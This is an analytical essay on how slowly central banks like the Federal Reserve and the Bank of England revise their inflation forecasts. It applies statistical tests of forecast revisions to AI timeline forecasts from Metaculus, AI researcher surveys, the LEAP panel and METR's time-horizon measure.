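# What central banks' slow forecast revisions imply for revising AI timelines

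## Forecast revisions, structural breaks and AI timelines

Four times a year, members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve, publish inflation forecasts for the next few years. From 2012 to 2023, their first forecast for any given year was always close to 2%, regardless of inflation at the time. Later forecasts for the same year moved mostly in one direction, down in the years to 2020 and up from 2021. The San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024) traced this pattern and concluded that the typical forecast had been slow to adjust to new information.

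Central banks' forecasts are easier to check than most, because the banks forecast the same few quantities on a fixed schedule and official statisticians later publish the outcomes. Forecasts of AI progress now also inform large decisions, and the people who make them face a similar problem. If the pace of progress changes permanently, they may take years to accept it, but they may also mistake a temporary change for a permanent one and revise their forecasts too readily.

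### Errors, revisions and breaks

The forecasts for 2026 are a convenient example. The committee first published projections for that year in September 2023, when members expected inflation of 3.3% for 2023 and the median projection for 2026 was 2.0%. Three months later the median was still 2.0%, and the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2023) shows 17 of the 19 members at exactly that figure. Chapman University lists the later projections. The table leaves out the releases of 2024 and most of 2025.

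| Projection made in | Median for 2026 inflation | Change from the row above (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 2.0% | |
| December 2023 | 2.0% | 0.0 |
| December 2025 | 2.4% | +0.4 |
| March 2026 | 2.7% | +0.3 |
| June 2026 | 3.6% | +0.9 |

A *forecast revision* is the new forecast minus the previous forecast of the same quantity, so the June 2026 revision was +0.9 points. The revisions since September 2023 add up to +1.6 points. A *forecast error* is the outcome minus the forecast. Fed chair Kevin Warsh (2026) put inflation over the twelve months to August at about 3.6% in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*. If inflation for the full year is also 3.6%, the error will be +1.6 points for the December 2023 projection and zero for the June 2026 projection.

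*Under-reaction* means revising a forecast by less than the new information warrants, so that later errors fall on the same side as the revision. A forecaster who moves from 2.0% to 2.4% when the evidence already pointed to 3.0% will keep seeing outcomes above the forecast. The 2026 figures do not prove that this happened, because much of the rise came from fuel prices during the war with Iran, which nobody could have included in a 2023 forecast. Repeated revisions in one direction are a reason to look for under-reaction, but they are not enough to establish it.

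A *structural break* is a lasting change in a trend or in the relations that a model assumes. For example, US productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s and stayed slow for about two decades. The period between two breaks is a *regime*. The fuel shock is probably not a structural break. The St. Louis Fed's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Personal Consumption Expenditures Inflation Rate* and the earlier tables show that in June 2026 the committee raised its median inflation projection for 2026 by 0.9 points but left 2028 at 2.0%, so members evidently expected the shock to pass. Breaks are hard to identify mainly because a break and a passing shock can look identical in the first few data points.

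How a forecaster interprets those data points depends partly on the model. Economists build a *structural model* from assumed causal relations, with parameters that they estimate on past data or set by judgement. One example is the Bank of England's benchmark model, COMPASS, which has 18 observable variables. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, a review that the Bank commissioned, the former Fed chair Ben Bernanke (2024) notes that COMPASS holds long-run inflation expectations fixed at 2%, so inflation in its simulations eventually returns to target. That assumption is sensible while the public trusts the Bank, but if expectations drifted, the model would still show inflation returning to 2%. Purely statistical models rely less on theory and extrapolate from how variables have moved together in the past, so central banks use them as a check.

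*Real-time data* are the figures available when a forecaster made the forecast, before later corrections. Suppose the statistics office reports growth of 1.5% in January and corrects it to 2.5% two years later. A forecaster who saw 1.5% and lowered the outlook slightly did nothing wrong, though the corrected figure makes the decision look like a mistake. The San Francisco Fed accounted for part of this problem by measuring errors against the first reported inflation figure for each year.

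### How a central bank makes its forecast

A forecast round at the Bank of England takes five to six weeks and opens when the UK's statistics office releases the quarterly national accounts. Staff economists update last quarter's forecast with the new data. They first estimate the current quarter and the next one, using available data and short-range forecasts, and the rest of the forecast must start from those estimates. A separate group supplies the outlook for the rest of the world. In the second or third week, the staff show a provisional forecast to the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), the nine people who vote on the interest rate. The members question it and ask for changes, and after more meetings the committee signs off the three-year forecast in the week before the rate decision.

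COMPASS plays a smaller part in forecasting than its official status suggests. Staff now use it mainly to combine other models' output with human judgement and to keep the accounting consistent. No central bank relies on models alone, and Bernanke says judgement sometimes dominates. A *judgemental adjustment* is a change made by hand to a model's output without changing the model. For instance, MPC members came to believe that high inflation was feeding into wages more strongly and for longer than the models implied, so they raised the forecast paths for wages and inflation. These adjustments accumulate because the committee usually adds each round's judgements to those of earlier rounds. Bernanke uses *incrementalism* for the wider habit of making each forecast by slightly changing the last one, and warns that it can hide a change in the economy that nobody has yet recognised.

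Federal Reserve staff prepare a forecast before each of the FOMC's eight yearly meetings, and at four of those meetings the committee's members also submit their own projections. The Fed publishes the median, the full range, and a "central tendency" that drops the three highest and three lowest entries, without asking members to agree on one number. *Central Bank Forecasting* (Binder and Sekkel, 2023) describes how the Fed and the Bank of England differ in what researchers can study later. The Fed releases its staff forecast and the members' individual projections after five years, and adds the members' names after ten. The Bank of England publishes one forecast, which represents the committee's best collective judgement, and no separate staff or individual forecasts. Outsiders can therefore see how each member voted on interest rates but cannot tell whose view of the economy lagged.

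Both banks' forecasts depend on assumptions about policy. The Bank of England assumes that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, whether or not its committee agrees. Each FOMC member assumes the policy that member considers appropriate, which by definition brings inflation back to the goal. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed’s Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse*, a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, show that the FOMC's median inflation projections for two and three years ahead are almost always 2%, and read them as a statement of where policymakers want inflation to go. If they are right, the FOMC seems slow to revise partly because of the kind of number it publishes. Its first figure for 2026 was closer to a goal than to an estimate, and a goal will look slow to change when scored as a forecast.

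Both banks also publish the most likely value, which can differ from the average of the possible outcomes. In September 2023, 14 of the 19 FOMC members judged that the risks to inflation were mainly on the upside, while the median forecast for 2026 stayed at the goal. When risks are skewed this way, inflation will exceed the forecasts more often than it falls short of them, even if forecasters have taken in all the news.

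The FOMC may soon change the projections it publishes. In June 2026 Warsh declined to submit any, and Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* that a task force would review the Fed's communications, including the interest-rate projections it has published since 2012. Warsh has long complained that announcing a likely path for interest rates ties policymakers to it when the data change. The committee still released projections in September 2026.

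### What an AI timeline is and who relies on it

An *AI timeline* is a forecast, ideally a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated capability. Someone might give a 10% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2050 that an AI system can do any job a person can do from a computer. Most public timelines are just a single year, a range or a remark in an interview. The full distribution matters more for AI timelines than for inflation, because the possible dates cannot be in the past but may be many decades ahead. The most likely year, the median and the average can therefore easily be ten years apart, and two people who seem to disagree may be quoting different summaries of the same belief.

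AI companies give timelines in their executives' public statements and, more carefully, in documents about the safety of their models. Governments commission expert reports and planning scenarios. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine their users' probabilities on questions with written resolution rules. Research groups build explicit models or run surveys, and one group, AI Impacts, has asked thousands of machine-learning researchers for their timelines. The platforms' combined forecasts can change daily, but few of the other sources revise on a schedule, and their record is patchier than a central bank's.

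Several AI companies have safety policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. For example, once a model can give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, the policies require stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model. This protection can take many months to build, so a company has to start before its models reach the threshold. Its choice of when to start depends on a timeline, even if nobody has written one down.

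Legislatures need still more notice. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 with no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that powers chatbots. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and the act that entered into force in August 2024 had such a chapter. Budgets also have to be planned ahead. A government testing institute hires for the models it expects in two years, and a company that wants a data centre has to secure electricity well before it needs it.

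Errors in either direction do harm. If a timeline is too long, safeguards are still unfinished when the capability arrives. If forecasters shorten it too much after an impressive model release, policymakers can rush out rules for systems that do not exist, or funders can withdraw money from slower research that would have succeeded.

Much of the recent discussion leans on a single measure, the *time horizon*, which comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In simplified form,

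P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. Take h = 2 hours and b = 1. The model then succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person half an hour, on 50% of two-hour tasks and on 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% time horizon is thirty minutes. The figure measures the difficulty of the work in human hours and says nothing about how long the AI itself runs, which may be a few minutes. Critics question how well tasks with a clear pass mark stand in for ordinary work.

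The measure replaces a vague question about progress with a trend, which can break. Suppose the horizon of the best model is two hours and doubles every six months. Reaching a working month, about 160 hours, takes a little over six doublings, or 38 months. If the doubling time drops to four months, it takes 25 months, so a forecaster who misses the break predicts a date about a year too late. Twelve months after the change, the measured horizon would be twice what the old trend implied, but it is hard to tell whether a factor of two stands out from the noise in the measurements.

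### What the evidence has to show

AI forecasters can learn from the central banks' experience only if the banks' lag was avoidable, given what they could have known at the time, and if its cause also exists in AI forecasting.

The evidence on the first point is mixed. The San Francisco Fed found that the committee's past revisions, which members could see when they made new forecasts, helped predict its later errors. But Bernanke found that the Bank of England's accuracy had worsened about as much as that of other central banks and outside forecasters, which suggests that the shocks after 2020 would have caused large errors for almost any forecaster. One large miss is also weak evidence that a model is wrong. In December 2023, the Fed used twenty years of forecast errors to estimate a 70% band for 2026 inflation of 0.3% to 3.7%, so even an outcome of 3.6% would fall inside it. Bernanke treats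 repeated misses in the same direction as a particularly strong signal that forecasters should rethink their model.

Some of the possible causes of slow revision apply to AI forecasting better than others. If the FOMC lagged because it was publishing its goal rather than a forecast, AI forecasting has no close counterpart, except perhaps where a company has told investors to expect a capability by a certain date. Incrementalism could affect anyone who has a previous number to defend. A trend line with a fixed doubling time plays much the same part in an AI forecast as the fixed 2% plays in COMPASS. The trend line is reasonable until the regime changes, and then it pulls every new forecast back towards the old one.

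Inflation forecasts are also easier to check than forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Inflation has an official definition, and statisticians will publish the 2026 figure early in 2027. AGI has no agreed definition; one long-running Metaculus question uses a set of tests, including assembling a model car from its instructions. AGI may be a decade or more away, so a forecaster can revise for years without observing a single forecast error. AI forecasters have less history to learn from, too. METR's series begins with models from 2019, while official US productivity figures go back to the 1940s and contain more than one break. The closest thing in AI to an FOMC projection is probably a short-range forecast of something measurable, such as the time horizon of the best public model at the end of next year, because forecasters would learn the error soon enough to use it.

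## Measuring whether a forecaster revises too slowly

One test for slow revision uses only the forecaster's past revisions, not outcomes, which makes it useful for distant AI timelines. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, treated a forecast as weakly efficient if nobody could predict its next revision or its error from its earlier revisions.

An efficient forecaster's revisions are uncorrelated with one another. If she already expects in March to raise her forecast in June, she has the information behind that expectation and should raise the forecast in March. Her June revision will then depend on news that arrives in between, which could push the forecast either way. A positive correlation between revisions suggests that she responds to news gradually, and a negative correlation suggests that she overshoots and then corrects.

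If news justifies moving a forecast from 2.0% to 3.0% and the forecaster revises in instalments, covering half the remaining distance each round, she publishes 2.5%, then 2.75%, then 2.875%. Each revision is half the size of the last, so a reader who spots the pattern can predict the next one. Nordhaus tested macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts and found positively correlated revisions in 50 of 51 tests.

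The test works only if every forecast concerns the same event, such as inflation in 2026. Forecasts of "inflation next year" don't qualify, because the year they refer to changes. An AI timeline meets this condition as long as the definition of the capability doesn't change. If a forecaster tightens her definition of AGI between two forecasts, the revision reflects the new definition as well as any new evidence.

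A single event also yields few revisions. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) showed that pooling several events makes the test more powerful when each event has only a few forecasts. AI forecasters could pool questions about coding, mathematics and robotics, though questions affected by the same model release would add less evidence than the same number of independent questions. Pooling does not help with a forecaster who never revises, because she has no revisions to correlate.

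### Comparing errors with revisions

Where outcomes exist, economists mostly use a regression from Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*. They took the average forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists about the US economy, and estimated

error = a + b × revision

The constant a measures any bias that doesn't depend on the revision. The slope b is zero if forecasters fully accounted for the news when they revised. If b is positive, errors tend to have the same sign as the revision, which is under-reaction. A negative b is usually interpreted as over-reaction.

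The slope also gives an estimate of the *gain*, G, which is the share of a surprise, from 0 to 1, that a forecaster includes in the revised forecast. If the news justifies a move of one point, the forecaster revises by G and leaves an average error of 1 − G. The slope is the error divided by the revision, b = (1 − G)/G, so G = 1/(1 + b). If b = 1, the forecaster used half of the news, and if b = 3, a quarter.

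Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at about 1.2 for US inflation, which implies a gain of about 0.45. If forecasters revise at that rate every quarter, the average forecast reflects about 70% of a piece of news after two quarters and about 90% after a year. A lag of that length does little damage to an inflation forecast, but it matters more for AI, where several generations of models can come out in a year.

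The same slope can come from two kinds of behaviour. In a noisy-information model, everyone updates continually but moves only part of the way, because nobody sees the true state clearly. In a sticky-information model, some people update fully and the rest keep their old forecast until later. Easaw and Golinelli (2021) show in *Professionals Inflation Forecasts* that if a share γ keeps the old forecast, the slope is γ/(1 − γ), so b = 1 could also mean that half the panel did not update. The regression on averages cannot separate the two cases, although better data would help in the noisy case and a fixed date for updating would help in the sticky one.

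Easaw and Golinelli also found a second kind of inattention in how forecasters carry a shock from one horizon to the next. Someone can update next year's figure without working out what the news means for the year after. The Bank of Canada paper *Beating the “pros” with a semi-structural model of their own inflation forecasts* found that rigidity in the same US survey rose from near zero for estimates of the recent past to 0.81 for horizons beyond two quarters. If 0.81 is the weight on the old forecast, the gain at those horizons is about 0.2. Nearly all AI timelines extend much further than two quarters. A forecaster could accept that this year's models beat expectations and still not change their AGI date.

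### Testing probabilities

Forecasting platforms collect probabilities, which need a different test. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p over time. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero once the answer is known. If a forecaster updates by the rules of probability, her movement will on average equal the fall in her uncertainty. If she follows a question until it resolves, her expected movement is the starting value of p(1 − p).

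For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses is 25%, so the starting uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the starting uncertainty.

The equality holds because, in any one step, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − q), where p is the old probability and q is the new one. A consistent forecaster does not expect her probability to rise or fall on average, so p − q averages zero whatever p is.

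Suppose a forecaster's probability starts at 20% and rises to 100% in ten steps of 8 points. Each step adds 0.08² = 0.0064, so the whole path has a movement of 0.064. The starting uncertainty was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the movement was only 40% of what we would expect on average. This one path isn't enough to conclude that she revised too slowly.

One path cannot support that conclusion. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. Every day without one raises his chances slightly, so a winning campaign produces a smooth climb with hardly any movement. The big moves all happen in campaigns that a gaffe ends. The 20% question could work the same way if the probability either rises by 8 points at each step or collapses to zero. Suppose the odds of each make the forecaster's probabilities correct throughout. The smooth climb then happens 20% of the time and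 has a movement of 0.064. The collapsing paths have an average movement of 0.184, so the overall average is 0.16, as it should be.

The probability that an AI capability arrives by a deadline, such as the end of 2027, should often fall a little with each month that passes without it. A long, steady decline towards zero may therefore reflect good forecasting rather than slow revision.

The test therefore needs many questions. For 200 independent questions that start at 50%, a consistent forecaster's total movement should average 50, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that it will lie between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. For 20 questions, the same method gives no lower limit. These bounds allow for the worst case. For practical use, they recommend a standard test of averages once total movement reaches 3, which would take about nineteen resolved questions that start at 20%. Excess movement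 is easier to detect than too little movement, since wild swings in one question's forecast can be enough to reject consistent updating.

"Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" finds that geopolitical forecasters revised too much. Between 2011 and 2014, over three thousand people gave probabilities on nearly 300 events, and their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty warranted. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount. These results weigh against expecting people forecasting AI to revise too slowly, as central banks do, because people who update probabilities on a platform resemble the geopolitical forecasters more than they resemble a rate-setting committee.

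Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people over-react to weak signals and under-react to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster who follows daily news gets mostly weak signals. Evidence of a structural break is strong once enough of it has accumulated, so she might over-react to every model release and still revise too little when the trend changes. A single score over all her questions would average the two errors.

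The movement test also misses some problems. Random noise in the reported numbers adds movement, so a careless forecaster who under-reacts can still pass. A forecaster who never sees a piece of evidence also passes, because her probabilities remain consistent with what she did see.

Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of point forecasts, however jumpy, could come from a consistent forecaster unless one knows how uncertain she was. An outsider who sees only that a forecast moved from 2040 to 2033 to 2029 therefore can't test whether the revisions were too small. The test also requires the spread of each forecast, because the squared changes in the average date should equal, on average, the fall in the variance. If the standard deviation of a timeline shrinks from ten years to eight, the variance falls by 36, and the average date should typically have moved by about six years. A forecaster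 who keeps growing more confident without moving the date has probably under-reacted, or was too uncertain to begin with.

### The FOMC's inflation projections

The San Francisco Fed study takes the second approach, comparing errors with revisions. For each calendar year from 2012 to 2023, the researchers tracked the midpoint of the FOMC's central tendency from the first projection, made about three years ahead, to the last, made that December. They then tested whether the cumulative revision from the first projection to each release helped predict the remaining error. They ran the regression separately for the years before and after the inflation surge began.

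| Calendar years | Number of years | Average net revision | Average first-reported inflation | Forecast errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2020 | 9 | −0.54 points | 1.3% | almost all negative |
| 2021–2023 | 3 | +2.57 points | 4.6% | almost all positive |

The committee usually started from a projection of about 2%. By December of the year being forecast, it had made most of the necessary change in the earlier years and nearly all of it in the later ones, but members had most of that year's monthly inflation figures by then. The projections from the previous December are a fairer test of speed, because no inflation data for the year existed yet. Almost all of their errors were also in the same direction within each period.

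The regression is harder to interpret. The error left at any release is the total miss of the first projection minus the revisions the committee has already made. If all the first projections in a period miss on the same side, larger cumulative revisions will go with smaller remaining errors almost by arithmetic, and the researchers report this relation. In contrast, Coibion and Gorodnichenko's positive slope means that larger revisions go with larger errors on the same side. The better evidence of under-reaction is that errors stayed on the same side as the revisions for years at a time.

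Even so, the study has only nine outcomes in one period and three in the other. The committee published a dozen or so projections for each year, but these are all compared with the same outcome, so they add much less information than the same number of independent forecasts would. The three later years also belong to a single surge. Three independent errors, each equally likely to be positive or negative, would all have the same sign a quarter of the time, and the errors of neighbouring years are not independent.

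The FOMC was also no slower than outsiders. Figures accompanying *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, a speech by then Fed chair Powell (2025), include three forecasts from December 2021 for inflation without food and energy. All three put it at 4.4% for 2021. For 2022, the FOMC median was 2.7%, the Blue Chip survey of private economists gave 2.6%, and the median of Wall Street's primary dealers was 2.5%. All three forecasts therefore implied that inflation would fall by more than a third within a year. The FOMC may still have revised too slowly, but its errors do not show that anyone with the same data was quicker.

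### An estimate that no outcome will ever check

FOMC members also publish an estimate of the longer-run interest rate, the level at which they expect rates to settle once the economy has absorbed all shocks. No statistician will ever report the true figure, so this is the central bank forecast most like a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

One way to judge such an estimate is to compare it with another forecaster's. The New York Fed regularly asks the primary dealers, the banks and brokers that trade with it directly, for their own longer-run estimates. The table gives both medians for June of every second year, using the data published with Powell's speech.

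| June of | FOMC median | Primary dealers' median |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4.20% | 4.00% |
| 2014 | 3.75% | 3.50% |
| 2016 | 3.00% | 3.13% |
| 2018 | 2.88% | 2.75% |
| 2020 | 2.50% | 2.25% |
| 2022 | 2.50% | 2.38% |
| 2024 | 2.80% | 3.13% |

The dealers mostly moved first. They reached 3.5% in June 2014, fifteen months before the committee. When estimates rose again, the dealers reached 2.75% in October 2023, while the committee stayed at 2.5% until March 2024 and passed 2.75% in June 2024. The committee's median was 3.0% in June 2025 and 3.1% in June 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Fed keeps rates on hold as expected*.

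The dealers' record has problems too. In 2016 the committee reached 3.0% a month before they did. The dealers cut their estimate to 2.25% in March 2020 and were back at 2.5% by December 2022, while the committee's median hardly moved. Comparing the committee with a benchmark forecaster can show who moved first, but without a true value we can't tell whether the committee was right to hold steady in those years or was too slow to revise.

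Nordhaus's test also applies, since it doesn't require knowing the outcome. Of the twelve changes to the committee's median between January 2012 and June 2019, nine were downward, and all five changes from the start of 2024 to June 2026 were upward. This looks like a clear case of revising in instalments, but the correlation between one release's revision and the next is only about 0.1 over 2012 to mid-2025, which chance could easily produce. The median often stayed the same for several releases and then moved by a quarter of a point, so a test that compares only neighbouring releases misses most of the drift.

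Adding up the steps works better. Unpredictable revisions partly cancel, so steps of the size the committee took up to June 2019 would typically have moved the median about 0.7 points from where it began, but it fell by 1.7. However, that window starts at the median's highest point and ends when the long decline was nearly over, which makes the evidence of slowness look stronger. From 2012 to mid-2025 the net change was 1.2 points, against a typical 0.8, and a gap of that size is not unusual. Thirteen years of quarterly forecasts are too few to prove that the committee was slow, even though anyone looking at a chart would suspect it, and the records for AI timelines are much shorter.

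The spread of members' views changed well before the median did. FRED's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Fed Funds Rate* (2026), a series from the St. Louis Fed's database, gives the midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates. It moved away from 2.5% in September 2022 and reached 3.1% a year later, six months before the median first rose above 2.5%. Two members are enough to move this midpoint, so it is noisy. But an organisation that publishes only its median date for AGI would hide such a shift.

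### What happens when the slope can change

This method assumes that a forecaster's habits are stable enough for one slope to describe them. Several economists dispute that, and their objection matters here because the question is how forecasters behave when the world changes.

Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, ran the error-on-revision regression separately for 24 members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, each with more than 50 forecasts between 1969 and 2014, and found that the coefficients changed abruptly over time. They also showed that if inflation switches between regimes, fully informed and rational forecasters can produce a slope of either sign. The intuition is that a forecaster who correctly gives high inflation a 20% chance of ending each quarter will forecast a little below it, so her errors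 will all fall on the same side for as long as it lasts. The FOMC's errors for 2021 to 2023 come from a period of high inflation like this.

The slope for the average forecast varies greatly between periods. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, a summary of joint work with Frydman, Tabor reports a slope of 1.117 for the 1970s, narrowly short of statistical significance, and 0.072 for 1980 to 2019, indistinguishable from zero. The slope is positive again for 2020 and 2021, based on eight observations. By this account, the well-known result comes mostly from a few years of high inflation. When Tabor and Frydman used an algorithm to find the breaks, the slope was significantly positive only from 1972 to early 1974.

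According to the newsletter *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newer paper by Stillwagon tested the same survey for breaks over 1969 to 2016 and found that the average forecast under-reacted only after 1999. In the earlier periods the slope was insignificant but the constant was significant, meaning that forecasters missed in one direction by an amount that changed from period to period and had little to do with their revisions. The older analysis found under-reaction in the early 1970s and almost nowhere else. Both analyses reject a single constant slope, but their disagreement over dates suggests that neither has established when forecasters were slow. Researchers who divide a short AI record into periods should expect the same problem.

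Averaging can also hide a bias that appears only in some conditions. The newsletter describes a study by Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita, who found that the European Central Bank's inflation forecasts were unbiased over the full sample. But when inflation was above 1.8%, the bank under-predicted it by 0.10 to 0.37 percentage points, even with the 2021–22 surge left out. An AI forecaster might likewise have a good average record and still be consistently late when progress is fast.

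A group's average forecast can also under-react when its individual members over-react. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found a negative slope for individual forecasters in the US survey, which they read as over-reaction, even though the slope for the average is positive. Suppose each forecaster sees a private reading of the trend, and the noise in these readings has twice the variance of the true changes. The best response is to revise by a third of the reading. If everyone revises by half, each of them over-reacts, and the regression on individuals gives a slope of −1/3. In the average forecast the noise cancels, so the group under-reacts by moving only half of the way to the truth, and the slope is +1.

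Economists have not settled whether individuals over-react to news. Stillwagon's individual-level slopes are negative in every period, which indicates over-reaction. But Fuhrer, in a Boston Fed paper, examined individual responses in the US survey, its European counterpart and the University of Michigan's survey of consumers, and found that people significantly under-react. If a committee is slow because each member is slow, members should move further on the same evidence. If its members already over-react, moving further would make their forecasts worse, and the committee would do better to pool their evidence before anyone submits a number. The Fed releases individual projections after five years, so researchers can check whether FOMC members over-react or under-react. A forecasting platform could allow the same check much sooner by publishing each user's history along with the median.

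## How AI forecasters have revised so far

Metaculus users have answered the same question about general AI since August 2020, so their median is the AI forecast that most resembles the FOMC's projections for a single year. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the 2020 median at 50 years away. The 2025 and July 2026 values come from copies of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and of related Metaculus pages. The March 2026 value comes from Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

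| Forecast made in | Median date for general AI | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | |

Whether a 40-year fall in the median over less than five years shows slow revision depends largely on the path. In the movement test, a single 40-year jump contributes 1,600, which is the variance of a forecast with a standard deviation of 40 years. Someone who expected to wait half a century could easily have been that uncertain. Ten steps of four years contribute only 160. To run the test, a researcher would need the platform's day-by-day history and the full distribution from 2020, and would still have data on only one question.

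Metaculus users have sharply revised their forecast at least once. On an easier question about "weakly general" AI, their median moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to the AI news site The Decoder. They seem to have revised too far, because January 2026 passed and the median in July was September 2027. However, the question requires a single system to pass every test on a list that includes exam maths and an old video game, so the date may have slipped because nobody tried one system on all of them.

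In 2025 the median forecast date for general AI moved 3.2 years later in eight months, and by July 2026 users had moved it 2.6 years earlier again. The middle half of the distribution also widened, from 11.5 years to almost 17. Evidence should narrow a forecast on average, but it can sometimes widen one. If an early date starts to look unlikely, its probability shifts to later dates, which in a timeline are spread over a long tail.

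Some of the movement may reflect a change in who was answering, since the number of forecasters rose from about 1,500 to 1,800 over the same eight months. 80,000 Hours also points out that the definition includes robotic skills, which lag behind software, so a forecaster could be amazed by an AI programmer and still have little reason to change the date.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016 and repeated the questions in 2022 and 2023. She asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061 in the first survey, about 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. The median moved about a year earlier between 2016 and 2022, when GPT-2 and the first DALL-E image generator came out, and about 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out.

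Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the first two surveys in more detail. Both covered the same 32 milestones, such as writing a high school essay or winning at poker. Between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if the researchers had kept to their 2016 dates, and it would have moved six years later if they had always said "about five years from now".

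The slip to later dates was in the wrong direction. By the time Alexander graded the 2022 answers, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the researchers predicted and eight of them earlier than their 90% ranges allowed. In the regression of errors on revisions, moving a date later before an early arrival pushes the slope below zero. A negative slope is usually a sign of over-reaction, but the researchers had probably not over-reacted to any news. They seem to have given a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, and kept to that number as the technology advanced.

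Some forecasters had not heard that a milestone had already been reached. In 2019 an AI called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion, but the 2022 survey respondents still put that milestone in 2027. Advice on how much weight to give new evidence doesn't help forecasters who haven't seen the evidence.

Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so the surveys don't show how far individuals revised their forecasts. The wording of the question also affects forecasts more than several years of AI progress do. When Grace asked in 2016 about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the median answer was 2138 instead of 2061.

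The researchers revised their mathematics forecasts sharply, but not by enough. Their date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top journal fell from 2066 in the first survey to 2037 in the second. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that another survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024, gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026.

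### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids one weakness of these surveys by returning to the same people. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project with AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting political events). The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

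The panel has so far published one clear before-and-after comparison, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 of the century and 9 of the millennium. The averages cover only members who answered both times.

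| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. But 74% of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point, so the averages hide a good deal of movement in both directions. Neither of the standard tests can be run yet, because each person has made only one revision, which leaves no second revision to correlate it with, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

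The spring survey, the panel's eighth wave, also included a forecast that could be checked within weeks. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The institute asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

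The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published on 2 April before the survey opened, put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, 1.5 hours would grow to between 5.5 and 6.4 hours by December. Todd, a panel member who wrote an early-2025 case for AGI by 2030, forecast 6 hours and in October judged that to be on track. So at least the people who followed the measure closely could have avoided this lag. The three groups made the same miss on the same measure, so it counts only once.

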